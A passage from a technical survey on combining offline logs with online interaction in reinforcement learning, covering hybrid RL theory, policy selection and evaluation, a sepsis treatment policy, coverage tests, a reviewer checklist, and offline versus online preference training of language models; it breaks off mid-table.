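In Proposition 2, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give an example where a log and a few new episodes succeed together, although the log is not enough by itself and learning without it takes many more episodes. There is a starting state, a common state and a rare state, with three actions in each. An episode has two decisions, one in the starting state and one in the state that follows:

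- In the starting state, action 1 earns 1 and leads to the rare state with probability √ε, otherwise to the common state. The other two actions earn nothing. Action 2 always leads to the common state and action 3 always leads to the rare state.
- In the common state, action 1 earns 1/2 + 6ε on average and the others earn 1/2.
- In the rare state, one action earns 1/2 on average and the others earn nothing. The good action is action 1 in one version of the problem and action 2 in the other.

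The log has plenty of records of everything except actions 1 and 2 in the rare state.

The best policy begins with action 1 and reaches the rare state in a tenth of episodes. A learner with only the log has to guess which action is good there. In at least one version, it guesses wrong at least half the time and so loses at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 per episode on average, which is more than ε = 0.01. A larger log with the same gap wouldn't help.

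A learner without the log has to find the best action in the common state, where the difference is only 0.06, and this takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes. A learner with the log already has this information and only needs to study the rare state. An error there counts a tenth as much, so an accuracy of about 0.1 is enough, which takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries of each action. The learner can reach the rare state at will by starting with action 3, although it gives up a reward of 1 each time.

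FTPEDEL needs more episodes than this because it doesn't know in advance how to reach the rare state. It has to learn how to explore, and the term C/ε^(8/5) is the cost of doing so. Without constants, the growth rates give these figures for ε = 0.01:

| Approach | Growth rate | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Fails at any log size | – |
| New episodes only | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Log and FTPEDEL | 1/ε^(8/5) | about 1,600 |
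| Log and direct visits to the rare state | 1/ε | 100 |

The figures show how the number of episodes needed grows as ε shrinks, not how many a real learner would run. A learner that knew about the two versions would need very few. If rewards are 0 or 1, five tries of action 1 in the rare state are enough, because a good action would give 0 on all five only about 3 percent of the time.

### What makes FTPEDEL impractical

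Like its offline version, FTPEDEL has to enumerate its candidate policies. ICU-Sepsis has 713 states and 25 treatments, so there are about 10⁹⁹⁷ ways to assign one treatment to each state, even if the choice doesn't change over time.

The guarantee also depends on an eigenvalue assumption. At every step, some way of exploring must produce records in every feature direction, and C grows as the worst-covered direction becomes harder to reach. Read literally, this rules out any problem with a fixed starting state and more features than actions, because all first-step records come from that one state. The three-state example has nine features and three actions, so it violates the assumption, although Wagenmaker and Pacchiano state that the example satisfies it. The natural fix is to use separate features for each step and leave out state-action combinations that can't occur at that step.

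The term C/ε^(8/5) is smaller than the 1/ε² term only when ε is small enough. If C is 100 times the constant in front of 1/ε², ε must be below 0.00001. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano expect that a more careful analysis would remove the C/ε^(8/5) term for some logs, but they don't know how to remove it in general.

FTPEDEL is therefore more useful as a guide to collecting data than as an algorithm to run. An analyst can apply its principle by using the log to compute upper bounds on the policies' values, finding the policies that might still beat the chosen one, and collecting more records of the states and actions that those policies reach but the log rarely contains.

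### Other ways to combine a log with interaction

Theorists call learning from a log and new episodes together hybrid reinforcement learning. Some of its results seem to contradict the three-state example. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, prove that in the worst case a learner can't gain by mixing the two approaches. Their learner has a reference policy instead of a log, and it pays for every episode, including those it runs with the reference policy. Let C⋆ be the coverage constant of data from the reference policy. Any algorithm then needs at least on the order of

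H³·S·min(C⋆, A)/ε²

episodes. For small ε, a learner can match this by running only the reference policy and learning from the results if C⋆ is below A, or by exploring from scratch if it isn't.

The proof uses a collection of separate bandits in which the reference policy picks at random among C⋆ of the A actions, always including the best one. If C⋆ is 5 and A is 25, the reference policy narrows the choice from 25 actions to five, but the learner still has to compare those five. The three-state example doesn't contradict this, because Wagenmaker and Pacchiano don't count the logged data toward the samples the learner needs.

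Xie and colleagues find a benefit from mixing when the reference policy is good only up to some step h⋆. Their algorithm, HOOVI, follows the reference policy to that step and explores from there. Once it has learned the later steps, it learns the earlier ones by pessimism, using data from the reference policy. If C is the coverage constant for the early steps, it needs about

[ H²·h⋆·S·C + (H − h⋆)³·S·A·C² ]/ε²

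episodes. With H = 20, A = 25, C = 2 and a reference policy that is good for 18 steps, this is 13 times fewer than exploring from scratch. If the policy is good for only ten steps and C is 5, HOOVI's bound is more than three times worse than exploring from scratch. The theorem also requires a very small ε, below about 0.0007 in the first case, where total reward can be as high as 20.

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler method, Hy-Q, that also works with neural networks. Hy-Q repeatedly fits a value function to the log and all new records, runs the policy with the highest estimated value, and records the results. It doesn't add bonuses for unexplored actions, because it relies on the log to cover a good policy. If the fitted function wrongly gives another policy the highest value, Hy-Q runs that policy and the new records correct the error.

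Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard because rewards are rare. With a log of 100,000 records, it learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed to explore this game. It also learned from a log in which half the records came from random play. Imitating the recorded actions failed on that log, and a standard offline method failed on every log they tried.

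This shows that a log can greatly speed up learning, but Hy-Q doesn't produce a certificate. In the ten-arm bandit, if its estimates for untried arms start and stay at 0, Hy-Q would pull arm 1 forever, even if another arm were better. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano note that Hy-Q's bound grows with (C⋆)², so it can be much worse than a purely online bound when the log covers no good policy.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, allow the log to miss part of the best policy's path. Let σ be the share of that policy's visits that the log misses, and C⋆(σ) the coverage constant for the rest. Their method first explores enough to estimate where policies go. It then runs two kinds of exploration, one that imitates the log and one that spreads out over the whole environment, and finally applies a pessimistic offline learner to the combined data. For small ε, it needs about

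- H³·S·C⋆(σ)/ε² episodes in total, counting the log, and
- H³·S·A·min(H·σ, 1)/ε² new episodes.

Suppose H = 20, A = 25, σ = 0.001 and C⋆(σ) = 2, with half of the data coming from the log. The total amount of data needed is then about a tenth of what online learning requires. If the log contains no records of the missing part, learning from the log alone has no guarantee, however large the log is.

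These savings may appear only at enormous sample sizes, because the proof also requires on the order of H¹⁸·S¹⁴·A¹⁴ new episodes, regardless of ε. Even with two steps, two states and two actions, that is about 70 trillion episodes.

Li and colleagues criticise FTPEDEL for requiring coverage of all policies and for needing many samples when there are few states. The second criticism is fair. By their estimate, FTPEDEL needs on the order of H⁷·S²·A²/ε² samples, which for five steps (H), ten states (S) and four actions (A) is 25,000 times the usual online rate of H³·S·A/ε². The first is less convincing, because FTPEDEL doesn't assume that the log covers all policies. It collects the missing data itself, and it needs that data to prove its answer. The method of Li and colleagues can use less coverage because it doesn't have to show that the policies it hasn't covered are worse.

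To turn their theorem into a guarantee, the user would have to know σ and C⋆(σ), which depend on the unknown best policy. The algorithm doesn't need these numbers as inputs, but without them the user can't tell when it has enough data. Running the full H³·S·A/ε² new episodes would avoid this problem, but then the log wouldn't reduce the number of new episodes. The bounds for HOOVI and Hy-Q also depend on unknown coverage constants.

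### Exploring with a single approved policy

FTPEDEL and Hy-Q keep changing the policy they run, which is impractical if an ethics committee has to approve each change. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (Zhang and Zanette, 2023) uses the log to design one exploration policy, which the learner then runs without changes.

Their algorithm first maps the part of the environment that the log covers well. It keeps a transition from a state and action to a next state only if the log contains at least

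6H²·ln(12·H·S²·A/δ)

records of it. It replaces every other transition with a move to a dead end that pays nothing. The algorithm then practises exploring inside this model and mixes all the policies it used there into one exploration policy. After running that policy in the real environment, it uses the new records to compute the best policy for the mapped region.

The threshold doesn't depend on ε because the log only has to be accurate enough to plan the exploration. The new episodes provide the data needed to reach accuracy ε. With on the order of H²·S²·A/ε² new episodes, up to logarithmic factors, the final policy is within ε of the best policy for the mapped region. The user can make this claim without knowing C⋆, because the region depends only on counts in the log.

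However, the claim can be trivial. In the 20-step chain with four actions, the threshold is about 38,000 records for δ = 0.05. A log of a million random episodes passes this threshold only for the first two right actions. The mapped region then contains no reward, so every policy is optimal within it. Earlier results by Xiao and colleagues imply that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because a fixed exploration policy chosen without data can need exponentially many episodes.

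Zhang and Zanette also prove that the final policy is ε-optimal in the whole environment if the log has on the order of H⁴·S²·A·C⋆/ε records. This grows as 1/ε, whereas a purely offline learner needs a log that grows as 1/ε². But the stronger claim again depends on C⋆. The methods therefore allow different claims:

| Method | What the user may claim at the end |
|---|---|
| FTPEDEL | The policy is ε-optimal |
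| HOOVI, Hy-Q and the three-stage method | The policy is ε-optimal, if the user knows how well the reference policy or log covers a good policy |
| A single exploration policy | The policy is within ε of the best one for the mapped region |

All of these claims require that the log, if there is one, comes from the environment in which the policy will run.

### Logs from a different environment

The log may not match the live environment, because hospitals change their procedures and companies often train policies in simulators that are not quite accurate. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) points out that existing guarantees typically assume the same transition probabilities in both. A method from 2025 allows them to differ, but only if the learner can reliably reach every region where they do. This can be impossible when safety limits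 exploration. For example, a learner that avoids a medical complication won't find out if it has become more dangerous since the log was made. The 2026 paper seeks a method that can use the log under more general changes.

Two other recent papers extend the theory to different models. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) covers environments whose transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of known models. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) covers general classes of value functions, a direction Wagenmaker and Pacchiano had left open.

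A simulator, unlike a hospital, can also start an episode in any state. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) uses a small amount of expert data to choose starting states, and reports faster learning in a maze where rewards are rare. In the 20-step chain, for example, random actions almost never reach the reward from the beginning, but a learner that starts in the last state of an expert's path finds it in one episode out of four. It can then start one state earlier and work backwards. The resulting policy still has to pass a value test in the real environment, because the simulator may be wrong.

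## Choosing and testing offline-trained policies in practice

An offline algorithm has settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of a neural network or the strength of a pessimism penalty. Each combination of settings produces a different policy from the same log, so someone has to choose among them. Researchers usually run the candidates in a simulator and keep the best, but a hospital that has only its records can't do that.

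### Live tests behind offline scores

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that undocumented live testing makes published results hard to compare. They distinguish four ways to use an offline learner:

- Train one policy and deploy it without further changes.
- Train several, run them in the environment, and deploy the best.
- Train several, deploy one, and switch between them as results come in.
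- Train one, deploy it, and keep training it on the new data.

Many papers take the second approach without saying so. They report the score of the best candidate, but not how many candidates they ran or for how many episodes.

The number of live episodes can be very large. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies on 114 data sets from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. For most algorithms, they tried 200 combinations of settings on each data set and ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes, so tuning one algorithm for one task took 20,000 live episodes.

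Taking the best of 200 scores also exaggerates how good the winner is, as it did in the earlier log of 1,000 identical arms. Omi and colleagues reduce this by averaging the scores of the top quarter of settings. Newly trained policies gave nearly the same ranking of algorithms.

In these comparisons, the ranking of algorithms depended on tuning and on the choice of tasks. On 49 data sets, IQL, a well-known algorithm, did worse than BCQ with published settings but better after tuning. The best method on a random selection of 10 to 15 data sets, a common benchmark size, differed from the best method on the full set of 57 robot and maze data sets 20 to 25 percent of the time. The method that did best on the full set imitates short sequences of recorded actions, and the one that did best on Atari copies only the best recorded episodes. Neither method estimates the value of actions, so their success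 suggests that many of these data sets come from policies good enough to copy.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, had already proposed that researchers report results for different budgets, where the budget B is the number of policies a user can afford to run live. They sort the live scores of N trained policies as v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_N and compute the expected best score among B policies picked at random:

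Σᵢ vᵢ · [ (i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B ].

One example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, while CQL is a pessimistic method that uses them. A user who can run only one policy should expect a score of 1,794 from cloning and 1,773 from CQL. With three policies, the figures are 2,179 and 2,072. With 30, CQL reaches 2,832, while cloning stays at 2,179 because it had only three settings to try. If a paper reported only the final scores, CQL would look like the better choice for everyone, including users who can run only a few policies and should expect a higher score from cloning.

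This calculation assumes that running a policy reveals its exact value. Jackson and colleagues drop that assumption. They train 20 policies with each offline training algorithm, draw eight at random, and let a bandit algorithm choose which of the eight to run in each episode. After each episode they record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best. No offline training algorithm did well on all nine simulated tasks. Three methods that learn a model of the environment never beat behavioural cloning on the six tasks that didn't involve walking or running. Their developers had originally tested them only on simulated robots that walk or run.

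A few extra test episodes sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to "distractor policies", which have a lower average than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy earns 0.8 in every episode, and four others earn 1 in 60 percent of episodes and nothing in the rest. After one episode of each, the chance that at least one of the four looks better than the first, which has the highest average, is 97 percent.

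*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes separate tuning for each data set as common, but calls it too optimistic for users who can't test policies live. The paper instead uses one group of settings for each family of tasks. This is closer to what such a user could do, but some of the settings come from earlier methods, so other researchers' live tests may still have influenced them.

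### Ranking candidates from the log

Comparing estimated value functions by their average squared Bellman residuals on held-out records can favour the wrong candidate when the next state is random, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*.

Suppose the first step gives no reward and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The second step gives a reward of 1 from X and 0 from Y. The true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 in X and 0 in Y. A wrong candidate estimates them as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. On a log with equal numbers of first-step and second-step records, the true values have an average squared error of 0.125, all of it from the random transition at the first step. The wrong candidate's average is 0.0625, which is lower because its estimates for X and Y are closer together.

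Van der Laan and colleagues compare the candidates in pairs instead. For candidates Qᵢ and Qⱼ, they average

(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)(s, a) · [ Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ·Qᵢ(s′, π) ]

over the held-out records, where π is the policy they want to evaluate. The errors of the true value function average to zero under any such weighting, so a large average counts against Qᵢ. In the example, the true values get 0 and the wrong candidate gets 0.031. The full method subtracts a penalty to allow for the possibility that no candidate is exactly right, then selects the candidate whose worst comparison is smallest.

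Under further conditions, the selected function is nearly as accurate as the best candidate, but it may still be poor if every candidate is poor. The method also chooses among value estimates for only one policy, so a user with 20 policies has to run it once for each policy before comparing them.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) tested how well offline estimates rank policies. It compared estimated and actual values using the rank correlation, which is 1 if both give the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour, but quite low on the hardest tasks for a third algorithm that doesn't. Offline ranking therefore worked best where the candidates differed least from the behaviour policy.

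More recent methods also rank policies better on some logs than on others. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, trained a model on more than a million episodes from 80 simulated environments, adapted it to each of 15 logs, and used it to simulate the candidate policies. The rank correlation averaged 0.85 but ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 across the logs.

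A ranking that is good overall can still put the wrong policy first. On Hopper with a log of random actions, the correlation was 0.81, yet the top-ranked policy fell short of the best candidate by 0.37 on the benchmark's normalised scale. On another log, the correlation was only 0.31, but the shortfall was smaller, at 0.11. One reason suggested by Yin, Wu and colleagues is that their model can't predict a reward outside the range in its training data, so it may underestimate the best policies when the log comes from poor ones.

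When Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tested several offline selection methods, none was best in every setting, and picking policies at random was often competitive when the online evaluation budget was small. An offline ranking can help a team discard obvious failures before a live test. However, a claim about the chosen policy needs a bound on its value, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### The sepsis policy

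Medicine rarely allows this kind of live selection. The AI Clinician, a sepsis program by Komorowski and colleagues, sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours and suggests doses of fluid and a vasopressor. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Tuning one algorithm with 20,000 live episodes would require more patients than that.

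The 2018 study estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling, which relies on the patient histories in which the doctors' decisions matched the policy's at every step. If doctors agreed with the policy 70 percent of the time at each of 20 decisions, only about 14 of the 17,083 histories would match, and one death would change the estimated survival rate by seven percentage points.

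With so few matches, the choice of estimator matters a lot. A model-based estimate uses all the records, but it is reliable only if the 750 states capture everything relevant about a patient. The results of Gottesman and colleagues depended heavily on how they formed the states.

Differences in how ill the patients were could also explain why mortality was lowest among those whose doses matched the policy's, even if the dose had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 mild and 100 severe cases, 10 percent of the mild cases and 40 percent of the severe ones die, whatever the dose. The policy always recommends a low dose, and doctors give one to 90 of the mild cases and 30 of the severe ones. Of the 120 patients whose treatment matches the policy, 17.5 percent die, compared with 36 percent of the other 80. Comparing patients within the same recorded state removes this problem only if the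 state captures how ill they are.

*Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes the system as a proof of concept. The 2026 analysis of ICU-Sepsis by Alif and colleagues defines the limits of the records more precisely by showing how much estimated patient survival under a policy can depend on treatments that doctors rarely gave.

Later experiments examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios. Experts chose half of them to include cases where the program's recommendations agreed with the recorded doses and cases where they didn't. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had critical care physicians choose from a grid of treatments that experts had rated. It compared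 how often they chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always accepting the advice. It also counted separately how often they chose treatments the advice mentioned, neighbouring treatments and all others, since advice can shift a decision without the doctor following it exactly.

A hospital would deploy the policy as advice to doctors, and the value of that advice may differ from the value of the policy. Suppose strict use of a policy would raise survival from 80 to 84 percent, but doctors accept its advice for only 30 percent of patients. If those patients are typical and the advice doesn't affect the others, survival rises by 1.2 percentage points. Survival hardly changes if doctors accept the advice mainly when the dose makes little difference, and it falls if they accept it mainly where it is wrong. Hospital records from before the program existed and written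 scenarios can't show how doctors' use of the advice affects patients. A trial would have to assign some doctors or wards to receive the advice and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

### From the log to a live trial

In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Standard devices keep the strength of the pulses constant. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) used data from earlier sessions to train controllers that adjust the strength, and estimated how well each would perform before any patient used it. In tests with four patients during clinic visits, the controllers relieved symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used less energy.

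The researchers followed a sound order, training on old data, screening the candidate controllers offline, and then testing them under supervision against constant stimulation, the existing treatment. The live results also let them check how well their offline estimates had ranked the controllers. But four patients are too few to reveal an uncommon harm, and supervised visits can't show how a controller behaves over months at home. The trial supports a claim of improvement over constant stimulation, but it doesn't show that the controllers are near-optimal, because the researchers compared them only with constant stimulation and each other.

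*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar plan for bus holding, the practice of keeping a bus at a stop to even out the gaps between buses. The learner uses records of buses that nobody held on purpose, so it has to infer the effect of holding from other variation in the data. Some settings produced policies that had learned nothing useful. The paper proposes ranking the candidates offline, running the top few in service, and keeping the one that performs best.

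If the operator runs each policy on a different day in that last comparison, differences in traffic and weather may decide the winner. Assigning policies to days at random over several weeks would reduce this problem. The winner then needs to be tested again on new days, since its score in the comparison is likely to be partly luck.

Live episodes can also improve a policy. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that choosing a policy and fine-tuning it usually draw on the same limited budget. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a varied set of candidates and decides during the live phase which to run and improve. This makes sense because the best candidate at the start may not improve the most. But fine-tuning changes the policy, so an earlier test doesn't cover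 the version that people will use.

Online services have an easier problem when each decision is independent of the others, as in choosing which article to show a visitor. Jiang and Xie note that companies often add a little randomness to such systems so that they can use importance weighting on the next log. If a website shows 5 percent of its visitors a random choice from ten articles, each article appears at least 0.5 percent of the time. No weight can then exceed 200, and the log has records for every article. At most 5 percent of visitors see a worse article as a result. In sepsis treatment, random choices could be dangerous, and the weights would multiply over 20 decisions.

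### Proposed coverage thresholds

Steier proposes a quick test of whether a log covers a candidate policy well enough to consider deploying it. Each record at a given step gets a weight w, which is the estimated probability that the policy visits that state and action, divided by their share of the log. The log passes if three conditions hold at every step:

- The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is at least 200.
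- The 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the leverage scores is at most 0.5.

A leverage score measures how much an estimate depends on a single record. With one feature for each state-action pair, it is roughly 1 divided by the number of records of that pair.

Steier calls the thresholds practical defaults and lists a test with known error rates as an open problem. The survey illustrates them with a ten-by-ten grid, where 5,000 random episodes fail all three conditions and adding 200 episodes near the weak spots is enough to pass. The survey introduces no new data or code, so the grid example is not an experiment. There is no evidence that policies that pass do better after deployment than policies that fail.

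The test can be wrong in both directions, even in a simple bandit. Suppose a log has a million records, and the candidate policy always chooses an arm that appears in 2 percent of them. Those 20,000 records have weight 50 and the others have weight 0, so the 99th percentile is 50 and the log fails, even though 20,000 records are enough to estimate the arm's mean to within 0.01. If the arm appears in only 0.9 percent of the log, its 9,000 records have weight 111, but the 99th percentile is 0, so the log passes despite having less data on the arm.

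The test can also pass a log that has no data on an action the policy chooses. Suppose we use the log with 10,000 pulls of arm 1 and no others to evaluate a policy that chooses arms 1 and 2 half the time each. Every record has weight 0.5, so the effective sample size is 10,000. The weights and leverage scores are also small, so the log passes even though it has no records for half of the policy's choices. The average weight would reveal the problem because it is 0.5 instead of 1, but the test doesn't check it.

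The third condition is not a useful test for large logs, because they all pass it. Leverage scores add up to at most d, the number of features. If more than 5 percent of n records had scores above 0.5, the total would exceed 0.025n, which is impossible when n is at least 40d. With ten features, for example, any log of at least 400 records passes.

Even a correct effective sample size of 200 may be too small for the decision. By Hoeffding's bound, 200 ordinary records give a margin of about 0.10, which is too wide to detect a few extra deaths per hundred patients. A failed test is a good reason to look more closely at the log, but a pass shouldn't count as evidence for deployment, and the analyst still has to compute bounds for the claim in question.

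### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer who has to approve an offline-trained policy can ask five questions, in this order.

1. Which claim does the team make? It may be near-optimality, improvement over the current policy, a minimum value, or only that some improvement exists. A claim of near-optimality needs an upper bound on what every other policy could achieve. If the team can offer only a lower bound on its own policy, the reviewer should reduce the claim to a minimum value.

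2. What does the log cover? Overall counts say little, because the old and new policies may agree on most decisions. The team should list the decisions where they differ, the number of records for each, and the share of the new policy's choices that have no records at all. It should also name anything that could have influenced both the recorded actions and the outcomes but is missing from the log.

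3. Which data chose the policy? The team should count every candidate, including those it dropped, and every live run it used for tuning. If the records behind the final estimate also helped to choose the policy, the bounds must allow for all the candidates. Otherwise the team needs fresh records.

4. What did the team test live? The reviewer needs the exact version of the policy, the number of episodes, the way the team assigned people or days to it, and how often staff overrode it. Results from a simulator or from written cases should appear separately. If the team changed the policy after the test, it should test the new version.

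5. What triggers a return to the old policy? The team should fix the measure, the threshold and the person responsible before the trial starts, and keep the old policy running alongside for comparison. Waiting for proof of harm is too slow. With five planned checks and a total error rate of 5 percent, Hoeffding's bounds for two groups of 1,000 patients separate only when their survival rates differ by about ten percentage points. A hospital should therefore go back to the old policy after a much smaller drop, even if chance could explain it, because a false alarm only delays the trial, while a missed one costs lives.

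## Offline and online training of language models

A hospital needs patients to test a treatment policy, but a company can test a language model on thousands of questions at little cost. The results still don't show whether different training would have produced a better model, and for many requests no program can check whether an answer is good.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for the next token. Theorists also treat a whole answer as a single action, which gives a bandit whose arms are all the answers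 the model could write.

### Fixed answers and fresh answers

After pretraining on a large body of text, developers train the model further to give better answers. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers. For each prompt, the data might contain two answers and a record of which one people preferred. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce the average of

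−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ).

y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other answer, π_ref is the reference model (the model before this stage of training), β is a hyperparameter, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

In online training, the model writes new answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences. Some tasks have verifiable rewards, which a program can compute, for example by comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution. One online method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight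 answers are correct, the difference from the average is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A checking program provides new information whenever it marks an answer. If a language model is instead trained with a reward model fitted to a fixed set of preferences, those preferences remain its only evidence about what people want, however many new answers it writes, because the reward model's scores depend only on them.

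### Checking an answer and certifying a policy

Suppose a checking program marks a model's answers to 738 random test questions and finds 70 percent correct. By Hoeffding's bound, the model's accuracy on such questions is, with high confidence, at least 65 percent. Since every question has a correct answer, some policy would score 100 percent. The model is therefore at most 35 percentage points below the best policy, which gives a certificate of 0.35.

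This is valid but not very informative. The developer probably wants to know how much better the same network could do with better training, and the limit might be 72 percent or 95 percent. The program can't determine that limit because it only marks answers that a model has written. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers, all eight are wrong 99.2 percent of the time, and the marks are then the same as for a problem the model can never solve.

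The certificate becomes useful when accuracy is close to its maximum. If 98 percent of 18,445 answers are correct, no policy can exceed the model's accuracy on those questions by more than 0.03, and nobody has to try other policies to know this.

For tasks such as giving travel advice or writing a poem, even the lower bound is unavailable. A reward model may give a high average score because of its own errors, so measuring how much people like the answers requires new ratings from people.

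### What the preference data have to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail if the reference model never gives some of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, so the data compare only the first two, which people like equally. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities. A model that gives each of them 5 percent of the time and the unrated third answer 90 percent of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference model.

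Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if DPO estimates the reward of each recorded answer almost perfectly. With β = 1, underestimating both rewards by 0.1 gives the third answer a probability of 9.5 percent.

The objective in their analysis is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, a penalty that grows as the model's own answers become less typical of the reference model. They prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most on the order of C·√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the estimated rewards on the reference model's answers. C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of any answer relative to the reference model, so the bound requires all-policy coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and C is at least that large.

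Online training with a reward model has a similar bound, but the reference model only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of itself, which is still a stronger requirement than single-policy coverage. Taken literally, the condition is hardly weaker than all-policy coverage for long answers, because a policy can raise an answer's probability from 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ to almost 2 percent and stay within a KL limit of 20.

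Online training aims for a much better-behaved policy. If r̂(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, the exact solution gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β). When all scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 1, no answer becomes more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was under π_ref. In principle, this could support a certificate, because the penalty rules out distant policies and no untried answer can add a large gain. But the certificate would apply only to the penalised reward, and real training doesn't reach the exact solution. The bound also grows to about 485 million when β = 0.1, which is too large to be useful.

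To test the role of the penalty, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on the model's fresh answers and needs no new ratings. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than a standard online method, so weak control of the divergence probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

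### Why online training can help without new information

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why training a policy with a reward model works better than training it directly on the preferences. They prove that the two approaches give the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact.

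In text summarisation experiments, models trained online clearly outperformed models trained offline in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They still won more comparisons when both approaches took the same number of training steps. Both approaches used the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became the new preference pair. Adding more prompts nearly tripled the online training data but barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the amount of data.

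Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. If the rule for judging is simple, the reward model can learn it from fewer examples. Online training then only has to search among policies that do well under simple rules, whereas offline training searches among all policies.

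This explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested it in two ways:

- When the summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point. With full-length summaries the gap was 10 to 12 points.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap with a reference summary written by a person, online training gave no improvement.

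Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L result can be read another way. A reward model without access to the reference summary is likely to score summaries inaccurately, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under most other explanations either. The experiments also covered only summarisation with one family of models.

If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training with a reward model makes better use of existing preference data but adds no new evidence about those preferences. The resulting policy may be much better, but the reward model's scores during training can't be used to test whether it is.

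### How fresh the answers need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares training schedules that differ in how often they replace the model that writes the answers. In the offline version, the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. In the online version, the latest model writes new answers for every update. The semi-online versions switch to the latest model every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

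They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems scored by a checking program and, separately, on ordinary user requests scored by a reward model. The table shows percentage accuracy on two maths tests and the scores other language models gave on two tests of general answers.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
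| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
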